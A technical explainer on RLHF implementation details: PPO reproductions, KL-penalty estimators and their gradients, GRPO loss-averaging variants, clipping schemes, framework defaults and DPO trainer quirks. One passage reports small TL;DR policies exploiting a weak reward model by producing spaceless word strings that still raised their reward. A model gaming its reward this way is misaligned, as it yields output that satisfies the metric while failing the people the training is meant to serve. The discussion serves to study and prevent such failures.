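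Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's first RLHF experiments on language models, using the code OpenAI released in 2019 as a reference. That code used an early version of TensorFlow and would run only on a machine with eight 32 GB V100 GPUs, and some of the training data had disappeared. With substitute data, a new PyTorch version closely matched the learning curves of OpenAI's code on two tasks, continuing a text with positive sentiment and continuing it descriptively. Summarization was harder, as one run took almost four days and cost about $3,000 at the rental price of the time, and the model overfitted.

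Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, studied summarization using OpenAI's TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts with human summaries. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size and the same learning rate at every stage. Supervised fine-tuning used 116,722 summaries, reward model training used 92,858 comparisons, and PPO used a million generated summaries. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the human ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also did better than OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

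The table compares four of the details in these projects with GRPO on verifiable rewards, which is now the more common setup.

| Detail | 2019 code, reproduced in 2023 | TL;DR, 2024 | GRPO with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward scale | Mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's completions | Mean 0 on human summaries | Usually 0 or 1, then normalized within each group |
| Critic's starting point | Output layer set to zero | Copy of the reward model | No critic |
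| Badly ended completions | Reward of −1 if there is no full stop between tokens 16 and 24 | Reward of −1 if there is no end-of-text token | Usually 0 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Starts at 0.15 and adapts to keep the divergence near 6 | 0.05 | Zero by default in TRL |

Reward normalization matters because the reward model's training loss depends only on differences between scores. If the scores on the starting model's completions have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the 2019 code multiplies every score by 0.5 and subtracts 1.5. Without a fixed scale, the same $\beta$ could impose a much stronger penalty with one reward model than with another.

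Starting the critic from the reward model gives it useful predictions from the first step. The TL;DR reward model is trained to score a summary only at its end-of-text token, so its output at other tokens has no defined meaning. Huang and colleagues found that this output was almost always negative. Their code therefore samples 53 tokens, cuts the text at the first end-of-text token and gives a fixed reward of −1 if there isn't one. This penalty also trains the policy to keep summaries short.

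OpenAI's code also "whitens" the advantages in each batch, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It whitens the rewards too, but keeps their mean. In the TL;DR experiments, whitening the rewards made summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 judged them less favorably.

GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, much like advantage whitening, which can cause trouble when a reward model gives nearly identical scores. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of four rewards that alternate between 0.99999 and 1.00001. Normalization turns them into advantages of −0.87 and 0.87, as if half the answers were clearly worse. Setting a minimum of 0.1 for the standard deviation would reduce these advantages to 0.0001.

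Two other details still matter without a critic. Both projects turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it changes the token probabilities from one pass to the next. With dropout on, the importance ratios would differ from 1 even before the first update. The trainer also has to divide the model's raw outputs by the sampling temperature before computing probabilities. When Hugging Face left out this step in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance fell.

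### The two versions of Adam

The most surprising difference was in the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of its gradient's size. A small constant, $\varepsilon$, keeps this divisor from getting too close to zero. TensorFlow and PyTorch apply the constant at different points in the calculation. With the same setting, PyTorch's version is equivalent to using

$$\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$$

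in TensorFlow, where $t$ is the number of updates and $\beta_2$ is usually 0.999. (This $\beta_2$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) The effective constant is only 3% of $\varepsilon$ at the first update, and reaches 80% after 1,000. Early updates in PyTorch can therefore be much larger for weights with small gradients.

To test this, Hugging Face replayed the same prompts, completions and rewards with both optimizers and measured how far the policy moved over the first two epochs:

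| | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Highest importance ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Lowest importance ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The choice between TensorFlow's and PyTorch's Adam barely affected final performance with the smallest GPT-2 model. With the larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version produced sharp jumps in KL divergence, up to 17.5 in one run. Current trainers are built on PyTorch and presumably use its version. The TL;DR project also ran on PyTorch and still got good results from the larger models, so the difference matters mainly for matching an old TensorFlow run exactly.

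### Three estimates of the KL divergence

The TL;DR experiments also show that a KL penalty doesn't always keep a model close to its starting point. Two of the runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from their reward, but their reward model scores rose by more than this, so their total reward still increased. Their summaries were strings of words without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human summaries less than 20% of the time. The reward model was probably part of the problem, since the 1-billion-parameter version agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than chance.

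RLHF normally penalizes the reverse KL divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ is an average over text $y$ sampled from the policy. The forward KL divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, swaps the two models and averages over text from the reference model.

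Nobody can average over every possible completion, so frameworks estimate the divergence from the completions they have. With $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, the usual estimates are

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, popularized $k_2$ and $k_3$ in a blog post. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, but the policy now gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The true reverse KL divergence is 0.193.

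| Estimate | If the policy samples A | If it samples B | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| $k_2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| $k_3$ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |

$k_1$ and $k_3$ are correct on average, while $k_2$ is slightly too low. $k_3$ is also never negative, and its standard deviation here is 0.20, compared with 0.55 for $k_1$, so $k_3$ looks like the best choice.

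$k_3$ loses its advantage when the policy moves far from the reference model. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.99, the standard deviation is 4.5 for $k_3$ and 0.46 for $k_1$. $k_3$ is 0.19 when A is sampled, which happens 99% of the time, and 45 otherwise. Liu and colleagues showed the same problem with two bell curves, one much narrower than the other. The true divergence was 1.13. Averages over 10,000 samples ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 for $k_3$, but were always within 0.01 of the true value for $k_1$.

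### Why a good estimate can give the wrong gradient

A framework can put any of these estimates in the reward or in the loss. PPO traditionally subtracts $\beta k_1$ from the reward and treats it as a constant, like the reward itself. GRPO adds $\beta k_3$ to the loss, and the trainer differentiates it with the other terms. The two penalties produce different gradients, even though both estimates equal the KL divergence on average.

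The policy's weights affect the average of an estimate $k$ in two ways. They change the value of $k$ for a given completion, and they change how often the policy generates that completion. The full gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k\, \nabla \log \pi(y)]$$

The completions are already fixed when the trainer computes the loss, so differentiating $k$ gives only the first part. Subtracting $k$ from the reward gives only the second.

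In the two-token example, suppose a single weight $\theta$ sets the probability of A to $\sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to $\theta$ is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. The correct gradient is 0.222 for the reverse KL divergence and 0.300 for the forward KL divergence. Gradient descent on either divergence would lower $\theta$ and bring A's probability back towards 0.5.

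| Estimate | Average gradient when subtracted from the reward | Average gradient when added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.222 (reverse KL) | 0 |
| $k_2$ | −0.049 | 0.222 (reverse KL) |
| $k_3$ | −0.078 | 0.300 (forward KL) |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the reference model's probability drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on $\theta$. The remaining gradient is 0.2 for A, which the policy samples 80% of the time, and −0.8 for B, which it samples 20% of the time. Weighted by these probabilities, the two values cancel exactly, so the term adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference model.

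Differentiating $k_2$ multiplies those rates by $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which gives exactly the gradient of the reverse KL divergence, even though $k_2$ is the only biased estimate. Differentiating $k_3$ multiplies them by $1 - r$, which gives the gradient of the forward KL divergence.

With $k_3$ in the reward, the gradient has the wrong sign. The penalty is 0.584 for B and 0.095 for A, so training lowers B's probability further, although the policy already samples B too rarely. Adding $k_3$ to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient of 0.222, the sum of −0.078 from the reward and 0.300 from the loss.

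*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives these results for a general policy. (It uses "reverse" for what this section calls the forward KL divergence.) Tang and Munos point out that $k_3$ works in the loss only by accident, because its gradient comes entirely from the $r - 1$ term, which averages zero and is there only to reduce noise.

The forward and reverse divergences also have different optimal policies. Suppose A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy chooses B about once in 22,000 samples with the reverse KL penalty and about once in 21 with the forward KL penalty. Using $k_3$ in the loss may therefore produce a policy that keeps more of the reference model's alternatives than the stated objective implies.

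In a whole completion, an early token can lead to a passage where the policy and the reference model disagree strongly, so the early token's gradient should include the KL terms of later tokens. A penalty in the reward can include them, because PPO and similar methods credit each token with later rewards. A loss that adds up $k_2$ or $k_3$ token by token leaves those later terms out of the early token's gradient. Liu and colleagues show that $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss have the same gradient, but they treat the whole completion as one action, so the equivalence doesn't fully carry over to a token-by-token loss.

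All of this also assumes that the current policy generated the text, which stops being true after the first update if the trainer makes several per batch. PPO's importance ratio at least partly corrects for this when the KL penalty is part of the reward, but GRPO's separate KL term usually has no such correction. Liu and colleagues recommend multiplying that term by the ratio and clipping it as well.

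### Tests on language models

Tang and Munos first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 MATH problems. With $\beta = 0.001$, putting $k_3$ in the loss gave about the same reward for a given KL divergence as using the correct token-level gradient. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the two divergences were nearly equal.

They then removed the reward and trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two models started much further apart. This time the correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL divergence, while $k_3$ made little progress. Gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced it even faster. So the error can matter, but in ordinary preference training the model starts as an exact copy of its reference model.

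Liu and colleagues put each estimate in GRPO's loss and trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on 7,300 mathematics problems. Each batch had 32 prompts with eight completions per prompt, and the trainer updated the model once on each batch. The table shows average scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests.

| KL term in the loss | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
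|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| None | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| $k_1$ | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| $k_2$ | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| $k_3$ | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

As the theory predicts, training with $k_1$ in the loss was much like training without a penalty. The 7-billion-parameter model even drifted further from the reference model late in the run. $k_2$ kept the policy closer to the reference model than $k_3$ did, and training was smoother, but the final scores were slightly lower. The large gap between these two and the runs without a penalty is probably due to the coefficient of 0.5, which is ten times the value in the TL;DR experiments and 500 times what Tang and Munos used.

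In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, with coefficients from 0.05 to 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 7,500 MATH problems, with one update per batch. Using $k_3$ in the reward caused a partial or complete collapse at every coefficient, which is consistent with its gradient pointing the wrong way. Training with $k_1$ in the loss was unstable at two of the four coefficients for Qwen and three for Llama. With four updates per batch, every Qwen run with $k_1$ in the loss collapsed.

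The other two combinations were stable, and at the same coefficient $k_1$ in the reward always scored higher than $k_3$ in the loss. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH 500 and on three college science tests:

| Test | $k_1$ in reward, $\beta = 0.05$ | $k_3$ in loss, $\beta = 0.05$ | $k_1$ in reward, $\beta = 0.1$ | $k_3$ in loss, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH 500 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 61.4 | 58.8 |
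| Physics | 50.8 | 42.9 | 41.9 | 35.0 |
| Chemistry | 43.1 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 28.6 |
| Biology | 64.7 | 52.5 | 51.7 | 42.5 |

Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to the correct gradient. But the same coefficient may not restrain the policy equally in both places, and less restraint gave better scores throughout. The second and third columns of results are almost the same, so for Qwen, halving the coefficient of $k_3$ would have removed most of the gap. This explains the Llama results less well, since $k_1$ scored 46.2% on MATH 500 with $\beta = 0.1$ and $k_3$ only 41.9% with $\beta = 0.05$. A fairer test would compare runs that end at the same distance from the reference model.

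### What the frameworks do

Tang and Munos named TRL and the Allen Institute's open-instruct as libraries that these errors might affect. Shah and colleagues also named veRL and OpenRLHF. The entries for TRL and NeMo-RL below come from Pan's study of framework code.

| Framework | KL penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | Coefficient is zero by default, so ordinary GRPO runs have no penalty | October 2026 |
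| veRL | Among the libraries with a mismatch between the stated penalty and its gradient, according to Shah and colleagues | January 2026 |
| OpenRLHF | Includes $k_2$ in the loss, according to Liu and colleagues, who proposed it | 2025 |
| NeMo-RL | Corrects the penalty's gradient in every run that uses the penalty | Added June 2025, withdrawn, restored about a year later |

The NeMo-RL correction could be right even though NVIDIA's experiments with it showed no gain. Tang and Munos also found almost no difference when the KL coefficient was small and the policy was close to its reference model.

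A KL coefficient copied from one framework to another may have a different effect, because frameworks can differ in how they estimate the KL, where they apply the penalty and how they average the loss over tokens. To reproduce a run, a user needs all of these settings as well as $\beta$. Because TRL's default is now zero, a script that doesn't set the coefficient can train with a penalty under an old version and without one under a new version.

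### Dropping the penalty or keeping it

The case for dropping the penalty is strongest with verifiable rewards. It is harder to earn a high score with nonsense when a program checks the final answer than when a reward model judges the text. Reasoning training is also meant to change the policy a great deal, and a penalty limits that change. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, training without a penalty gave far better scores than training with $k_2$ or $k_3$, and Shah and colleagues got better results with smaller coefficients. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to keep the reference model in memory and run it on every batch.

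The case for keeping the KL penalty is stronger with a learned reward model. The failed 1-billion-parameter TL;DR runs show that a policy can exploit a weak reward model even with a penalty, and setting the coefficient to zero would have removed the only restraint on further drift. A larger coefficient might have helped, but so might a better reward model, since the runs with larger models used the same $\beta$.

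A KL penalty can also stabilize asynchronous training. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B on Countdown with very stale data, at an asynchrony level of 10. Training was unstable without a penalty. With $\beta = 0.005$, it was stable with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, but not with $k_1$ in the loss or $k_3$ in the reward. They didn't test whether fresher data or a stronger correction for staleness would have worked as well.

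People also use the penalty to keep a model from losing skills that the reward doesn't measure. The results from Liu and colleagues don't support this use, because the models trained without a penalty also had the best general reasoning scores. But those models started with low general scores and had little to lose, so the test is weak evidence about a capable chat model.

Very long runs may need a compromise, because a fixed reference model becomes outdated as the policy improves. ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning, puts $k_2$ in the loss and periodically replaces the reference model with a newer copy of the policy. The penalty then limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move from its starting point.

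## How the loss is averaged over tokens, completions and batches

GRPO computes a loss for every token, and frameworks average these losses into a single number for the optimizer. They do this in different ways, which changes how much the model learns from each completion. People call all of these versions GRPO. Masters and colleagues count five variants in TRL alone: four averaging rules and a switch for the importance ratio. They argue that two papers reporting GRPO training on the same task aren't comparable unless both name the variant.

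### Three averaging rules

Suppose a model answers a question twice. The correct answer has 10 tokens and an advantage of +1, while the wrong one has 100 tokens and an advantage of −1. The three main rules are

$$L_{\text{completion}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}, \qquad L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i |o_i|}, \qquad L_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{1}{L}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

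Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss of token $t$ in completion $i$, $|o_i|$ is the completion's number of tokens, $N$ is the number of completions and $L$ is a constant, usually the maximum length. With $L = 200$, the rules give these weights:

| Rule | Each token of the correct answer | Each token of the wrong answer | Weight × advantage, correct answer | Weight × advantage, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
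| Completion mean | 0.05 | 0.005 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Token mean | 0.009 | 0.009 | +0.09 | −0.91 |
| Fixed length | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | +0.025 | −0.25 |

The original GRPO uses the completion mean, which averages the loss over the tokens in each completion and then over completions. A 10-token answer and a 100-token answer therefore have the same total weight, so each token of the shorter one counts ten times as much. This favours short correct answers, but it also means that training discourages each token of a wrong 100-token answer only a tenth as strongly as if the answer had stopped after 10 tokens.

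DAPO, ByteDance's set of changes to GRPO, uses the token mean. By NVIDIA's summary, this is because the completion mean makes it harder to learn from good long answers and barely penalizes gibberish and repetition in bad ones. The token mean corrects this, but long answers can then dominate a batch. If one answer has 10 tokens and another has 1,000, the longer one accounts for 99% of the update. Lambert warns that this can encourage verbose answers. The advantages also no longer cancel out. In the example they add up to −0.82 instead of 0, so the update discourages the wrong answer much more than it encourages the correct one.

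Dividing by a fixed length gives the same relative weights as the token mean within a batch, but the weights don't depend on how long the other completions are. If the wrong answer had 190 tokens, the token mean would lower the weight of the correct answer's tokens from 0.009 to 0.005, while the fixed-length weight would stay at 0.0025. This rule is the closest to the theory, in which the gradient of the expected reward is a plain sum over tokens, because dividing by a constant only changes the scale of that sum.

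NVIDIA calls the case for the token mean "one reported result on one class of workloads, not a settled rule". The choice of average matters little when all completions are about the same length.

### The Dr. GRPO argument

The fixed-length rule comes from Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). They are a different team from the one that ran the KL experiments above. Completions had grown steadily longer while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and people often took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues argued that some of the growth could come from the completion mean, which penalizes a wrong answer less per token the longer it is.

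The problem is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined several popular open-source PPO implementations and found that all divided the loss by the length of the completion, although the PPO objective doesn't. They suspect that the habit comes from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because developers pack text into sequences of equal length.

According to Liu and colleagues, Dr. GRPO saved tokens by preventing wrong answers from getting longer during training, while reasoning performance stayed about the same. Verma's *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO when completions keep getting longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

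Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight answers with rewards of 0 or 1, the effect is as follows:

| Correct answers | Advantages without division | Sum of their sizes | Advantages with division | Sum of their sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +0.875 and −0.125 | 1.75 | +2.65 and −0.38 | 5.29 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.5 and −0.5 | 4 | +1 and −1 | 8 |

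Division raises the hard question's total advantage from 44% to 66% of the evenly split question's. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because very hard and very easy questions gain weight relative to the others. Evenly split questions still have the largest total advantage, although the largest single advantage goes to the one correct answer to the hard question. Verma therefore overstates the effect by describing GRPO as if it almost ignored evenly split questions.

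### Replies to Dr. GRPO

The word "bias" assumes that the goal is to raise average accuracy. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) discusses a result for large groups, which shows that dividing by the standard deviation is equivalent, apart from clipping, to maximizing a different quantity:

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

where $p$ is the probability of answering a question correctly. Raising $p$ from 1% to 2% increases this quantity about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Someone who wants the model to make progress on questions it almost never solves might prefer this. However, raising $p$ from 98% to 99% counts just as much as raising it from 1% to 2%, which is harder to justify.

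A compromise is to use one standard deviation for the whole batch, which keeps advantages at a steady scale without changing the relative weights of questions. One paper in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a list of methods with their TRL settings, combines this with the token mean and reports consistently better results than GRPO and DAPO.

Dr. GRPO's advantages are also nearly the same as those of RLOO, the older method that compares each completion's reward with the average of the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that RLOO's advantages are larger by a factor of $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the group size. For eight completions the factor is 1.14, which a slightly higher learning rate would offset.

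Dr. GRPO doesn't remove every bias either. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong contribute nothing, which distorts the advantages in the remaining groups. Suppose the model solves a question 5% of the time. A correct answer should then have an advantage of 0.95, but in a group of eight with at least one correct answer, the mean reward is at least 0.125, so the advantage is at most 0.875. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales these advantages but doesn't remove the distortion.

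Switching to Dr. GRPO also changes the size of the loss. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, when only one answer in a group is correct, not dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages nearly 3 times smaller for groups of 8 and up to 10 times smaller for groups of 64 to 128. Removing the division by length without replacing it with a constant makes the loss roughly 1,000 to 30,000 times larger. Adam mostly cancels a constant change of scale, but a fixed gradient-clipping threshold does not adjust to it. With a KL penalty, smaller advantages also make the same KL coefficient restrain the policy more strongly.

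### The reported gains of 7.3 and 15.7 points

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* doesn't support Masters and colleagues' use of Dr. GRPO as evidence that the averaging rule alone can have a large effect. They credit Dr. GRPO with gains on AIME 2024 of 7.3 points over SimpleRL-Zero-7B and 15.7 points over Prime-Zero-7B, "with no change to data, model, or algorithm".

Dr. GRPO changes both the averaging rule and the advantages, so even a controlled comparison with GRPO couldn't isolate the effect of the averaging rule. This comparison isn't controlled, because other teams trained the two models that Dr. GRPO's model was compared with. Liu and colleagues attribute their model's score of 43.3% to their whole training recipe. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, used only the harder questions in MATH (levels 3 to 5), chose a prompt template that suited the model, and trained for 27 hours on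 eight A100s.

The template alone can make a large difference. These are the AIME 2024 scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning:

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 template | 0% |
| Four worked examples | 3.3% |
| Qwen's mathematics template | 16.7% |
| No template | 20% |

(The paper lists the last score as 0.2, but the average in the same row is correct only if the score is 20.) SimpleRL-Zero's developers also used Qwen's template, so the template probably doesn't explain the gap with that model, though it could matter in other comparisons.

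The two gains are also numerically doubtful. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so with one answer per question, scores change in steps of 3.3 points. Liu and colleagues' 43.3% corresponds to 13 correct answers, but gains of 7.3 and 15.7 points would mean 2.2 and 4.7 more correct answers than the rival models. The gains could be right only if those models' scores were averaged over several attempts. Liu and colleagues claim only that Dr. GRPO maintains reasoning performance, so the figures are not evidence of what the averaging rule can do.

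### Gradient accumulation

If a batch doesn't fit in GPU memory, the trainer processes it in smaller micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once. This should give the same update as processing the whole batch together, but the way the trainer splits the batch can change the result, even when two runs use the same averaging rule.

With the token mean, it often doesn't. Suppose each of the two answers in the example is its own micro-batch:

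```
Wrong:   (sum of 10 token losses / 10  +  sum of 100 token losses / 100) / 2
Right:   (sum of 10 token losses  +  sum of 100 token losses) / 110
```

The first formula gives the tokens weights of 0.05 and 0.005, so it computes a completion mean instead of a token mean. Larger micro-batches reduce the error because their token counts differ proportionally less. The fixed-length rule avoids this problem as long as every micro-batch contains the same number of completions.

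In October 2024, Unsloth's developers drew attention to this fault in supervised fine-tuning. It affected Hugging Face's Transformers library, on which TRL depends, and other trainers that averaged the loss in each micro-batch. Users' loss curves changed with the number of micro-batches, though they had expected gradient accumulation to make no difference. Hugging Face fixed its trainer by first counting the tokens in all the micro-batches, then dividing each micro-batch's summed loss by that total.

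The same fault can occur when several GPUs process parts of a batch, because training libraries usually average gradients across GPUs. veRL avoids it by dividing the loss by the number of tokens in the whole batch and multiplying by the number of GPU groups that process separate data. If the two answers are on different GPUs, each token has a weight of 2/110 on its own GPU and 1/110 after averaging. If the caller doesn't supply the batch's token total, the July 2026 version of the function stops with an error when there are several groups, but uses the micro-batch's token count when there is only one. A developer who calls the function directly could therefore reintroduce the fault.

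NeMo-RL also divides by counts for the whole batch. TRL may still fail to do so in some runs. According to a note in Hugging Face's *Paper Index* as of August 2026, TRL's token mean covers all tokens in a batch but not in the accumulated batch. Anyone who relies on this mean may want to check which count the installed version uses.

### GSPO's ratio for the whole completion

The variants also differ in how they use the importance ratio. GRPO calculates and clips a separate ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ for each token. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole completion, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

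$$s_i = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \rho_{i,t}\Big)^{1/|o_i|}$$

Suppose one token in the correct 10-token answer has a ratio of 1.5 and the other nine have a ratio of 1. With the usual limit of 1.2, GRPO drops that token from the update but keeps the other nine. In GSPO, $s_i$ is $1.5^{1/10}$, or 1.041. The GSPO settings in the *Paper Index* limit $s_i$ to between 0.9997 and 1.0004, so the whole answer drops out of the update. In a 100-token answer, the same token would raise $s_i$ to 1.004, still over the limit.

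Users who switch to GSPO therefore have to change the clipping limits too, because GRPO's limit of 1.2 would hardly ever clip anything in GSPO. Even GRPO has no standard value. Hugging Face's settings for reproducing DeepSeek-R1 use $\varepsilon = 10$, which allows ratios of up to 11 and so almost turns clipping off.

On the first update from fresh completions, all the ratios are 1 and GSPO's loss is the same as GRPO's with a completion mean. The exponent $1/|o_i|$ gives the tokens in the example the same weights as the completion mean, 0.05 and 0.005, so Liu and colleagues' objection to the completion mean also applies to GSPO. NeMo-RL does not allow GSPO to be combined with the token mean.

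### CISPO's clipping

CISPO, which Lambert credits to the company MiniMax, keeps the token ratios but clips them differently. Its objective for each token is

$$\text{sg}\big[\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\big]\,\hat{A}_i \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$$

where $o_{i,t}$ is the token, $\pi_\theta$ its probability under the current policy given the preceding text, and $\hat{A}_i$ the completion's advantage. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the trainer treat the clipped ratio as a constant. A token outside the limits therefore has a limited weight instead of no gradient at all.

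The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies a token's gradient, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Dual clipping, an addition to GRPO, removes the gradient of a token with a negative advantage when the token's ratio exceeds a separate limit, here 3.

| Advantage | Ratio | GRPO | GRPO with dual clipping | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
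| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| −1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 1.2 |

The last row could come from a tokenization fault like the one described earlier. veRL's standard loss includes dual clipping with a default limit of 3, and NeMo-RL offers it as an option. CISPO also limits the damage, but it keeps changing a token's probability in the same direction after GRPO would have stopped, as the first and third rows show. Whether this helps probably depends on how many updates the trainer makes from each batch.

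### Options and defaults

These are the main settings in three of the frameworks. The TRL column follows the *Paper Index*, except for the default, which comes from Pan's study of framework code.

| | TRL | veRL | NeMo-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| As of | 24 August 2026 (latest stable version 1.10.0) | 9 July 2026 | 29 August 2026 |
| Token mean | `loss_type="dapo"` | `loss_agg_mode="token-mean"` | `token_level_loss: true` |
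| Completion mean | `loss_type="grpo"` | `loss_agg_mode="seq-mean-token-mean"` | `token_level_loss: false` |
| Fixed length | `loss_type="dr_grpo"` | `loss_agg_mode="seq-mean-token-sum-norm"` | not an option |
| Default | token mean, since August 2025 | token mean in the standard loss function, completion mean in the GSPO one | NVIDIA's guide names none |
| Division by standard deviation | `scale_rewards` | `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo`, on by default | `normalize_rewards`, on in NVIDIA's example |
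| GSPO ratio | `importance_sampling_level="sequence"` | loss function `gspo` | `sequence_level_importance_ratios: true` |

The veRL defaults are those in its loss functions, and a run's configuration file can override them. TRL and veRL both now use the token mean by default. Masters and colleagues write that the default averaging rule differs among TRL, veRL and OpenRLHF, but this no longer seems to be true of the first two.

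The option names can mislead. TRL's GRPO trainer now uses DAPO's rule by default, so users who want the original GRPO loss have to set `loss_type="grpo"`. Reproducing Dr. GRPO requires setting both the averaging rule and the handling of the standard deviation. The *Paper Index* example for Dr. GRPO sets only the averaging rule, so users who copy it should also check `scale_rewards`. In veRL, the fixed-length option divides by the padded width of the batch unless the user sets `loss_scale_factor`, so the divisor changes if that width varies.

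Changing the averaging rule partway through a project makes the loss curves incomparable. In NeMo-RL, the `token_level_loss` setting changes the scale of the reported loss and KL penalty. The average importance ratio and estimated entropy keep the same scale because they always use a token mean, so they are safer for comparing runs with different averaging rules.

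## How DPO trainers differ

DPO trainers have no rollout engine, critic or answer checker, so less of their code can differ. But the DPO formula uses the log-probability of a whole completion under two models. Trainers can differ in which tokens they count as part of the completion, what they cut from a long text, how they combine the token log-probabilities and where they get the reference model's scores.

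### From a pair to two token sequences

For each preference pair, the trainer joins the prompt to the preferred answer and to the rejected one, tokenizes both texts and masks the prompt. The policy and the reference model then each compute the log-probability of every answer token.

With the standard DPO loss, a trainer that did not mask the prompt would get almost exactly the same result as one that did. The prompt comes first in both sequences, so its tokens have the same log-probabilities in both and cancel when the loss subtracts one answer's score from the other's. The mask matters if the trainer averages log-probabilities over tokens, because the prompt would then count towards each answer's length.

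If a dataset has no separate prompt column, TRL treats the longest beginning shared by the chosen and rejected texts as the prompt, according to Hugging Face. For "The sky is blue." and "The sky is green.", the prompt is "The sky is". But if the comparison runs character by character, "It is blue." and "It is black." share "It is bl", and the model would learn from the fragments "ue." and "ack.". A separate prompt column, which Hugging Face recommends in *DPO Trainer*, avoids this problem.

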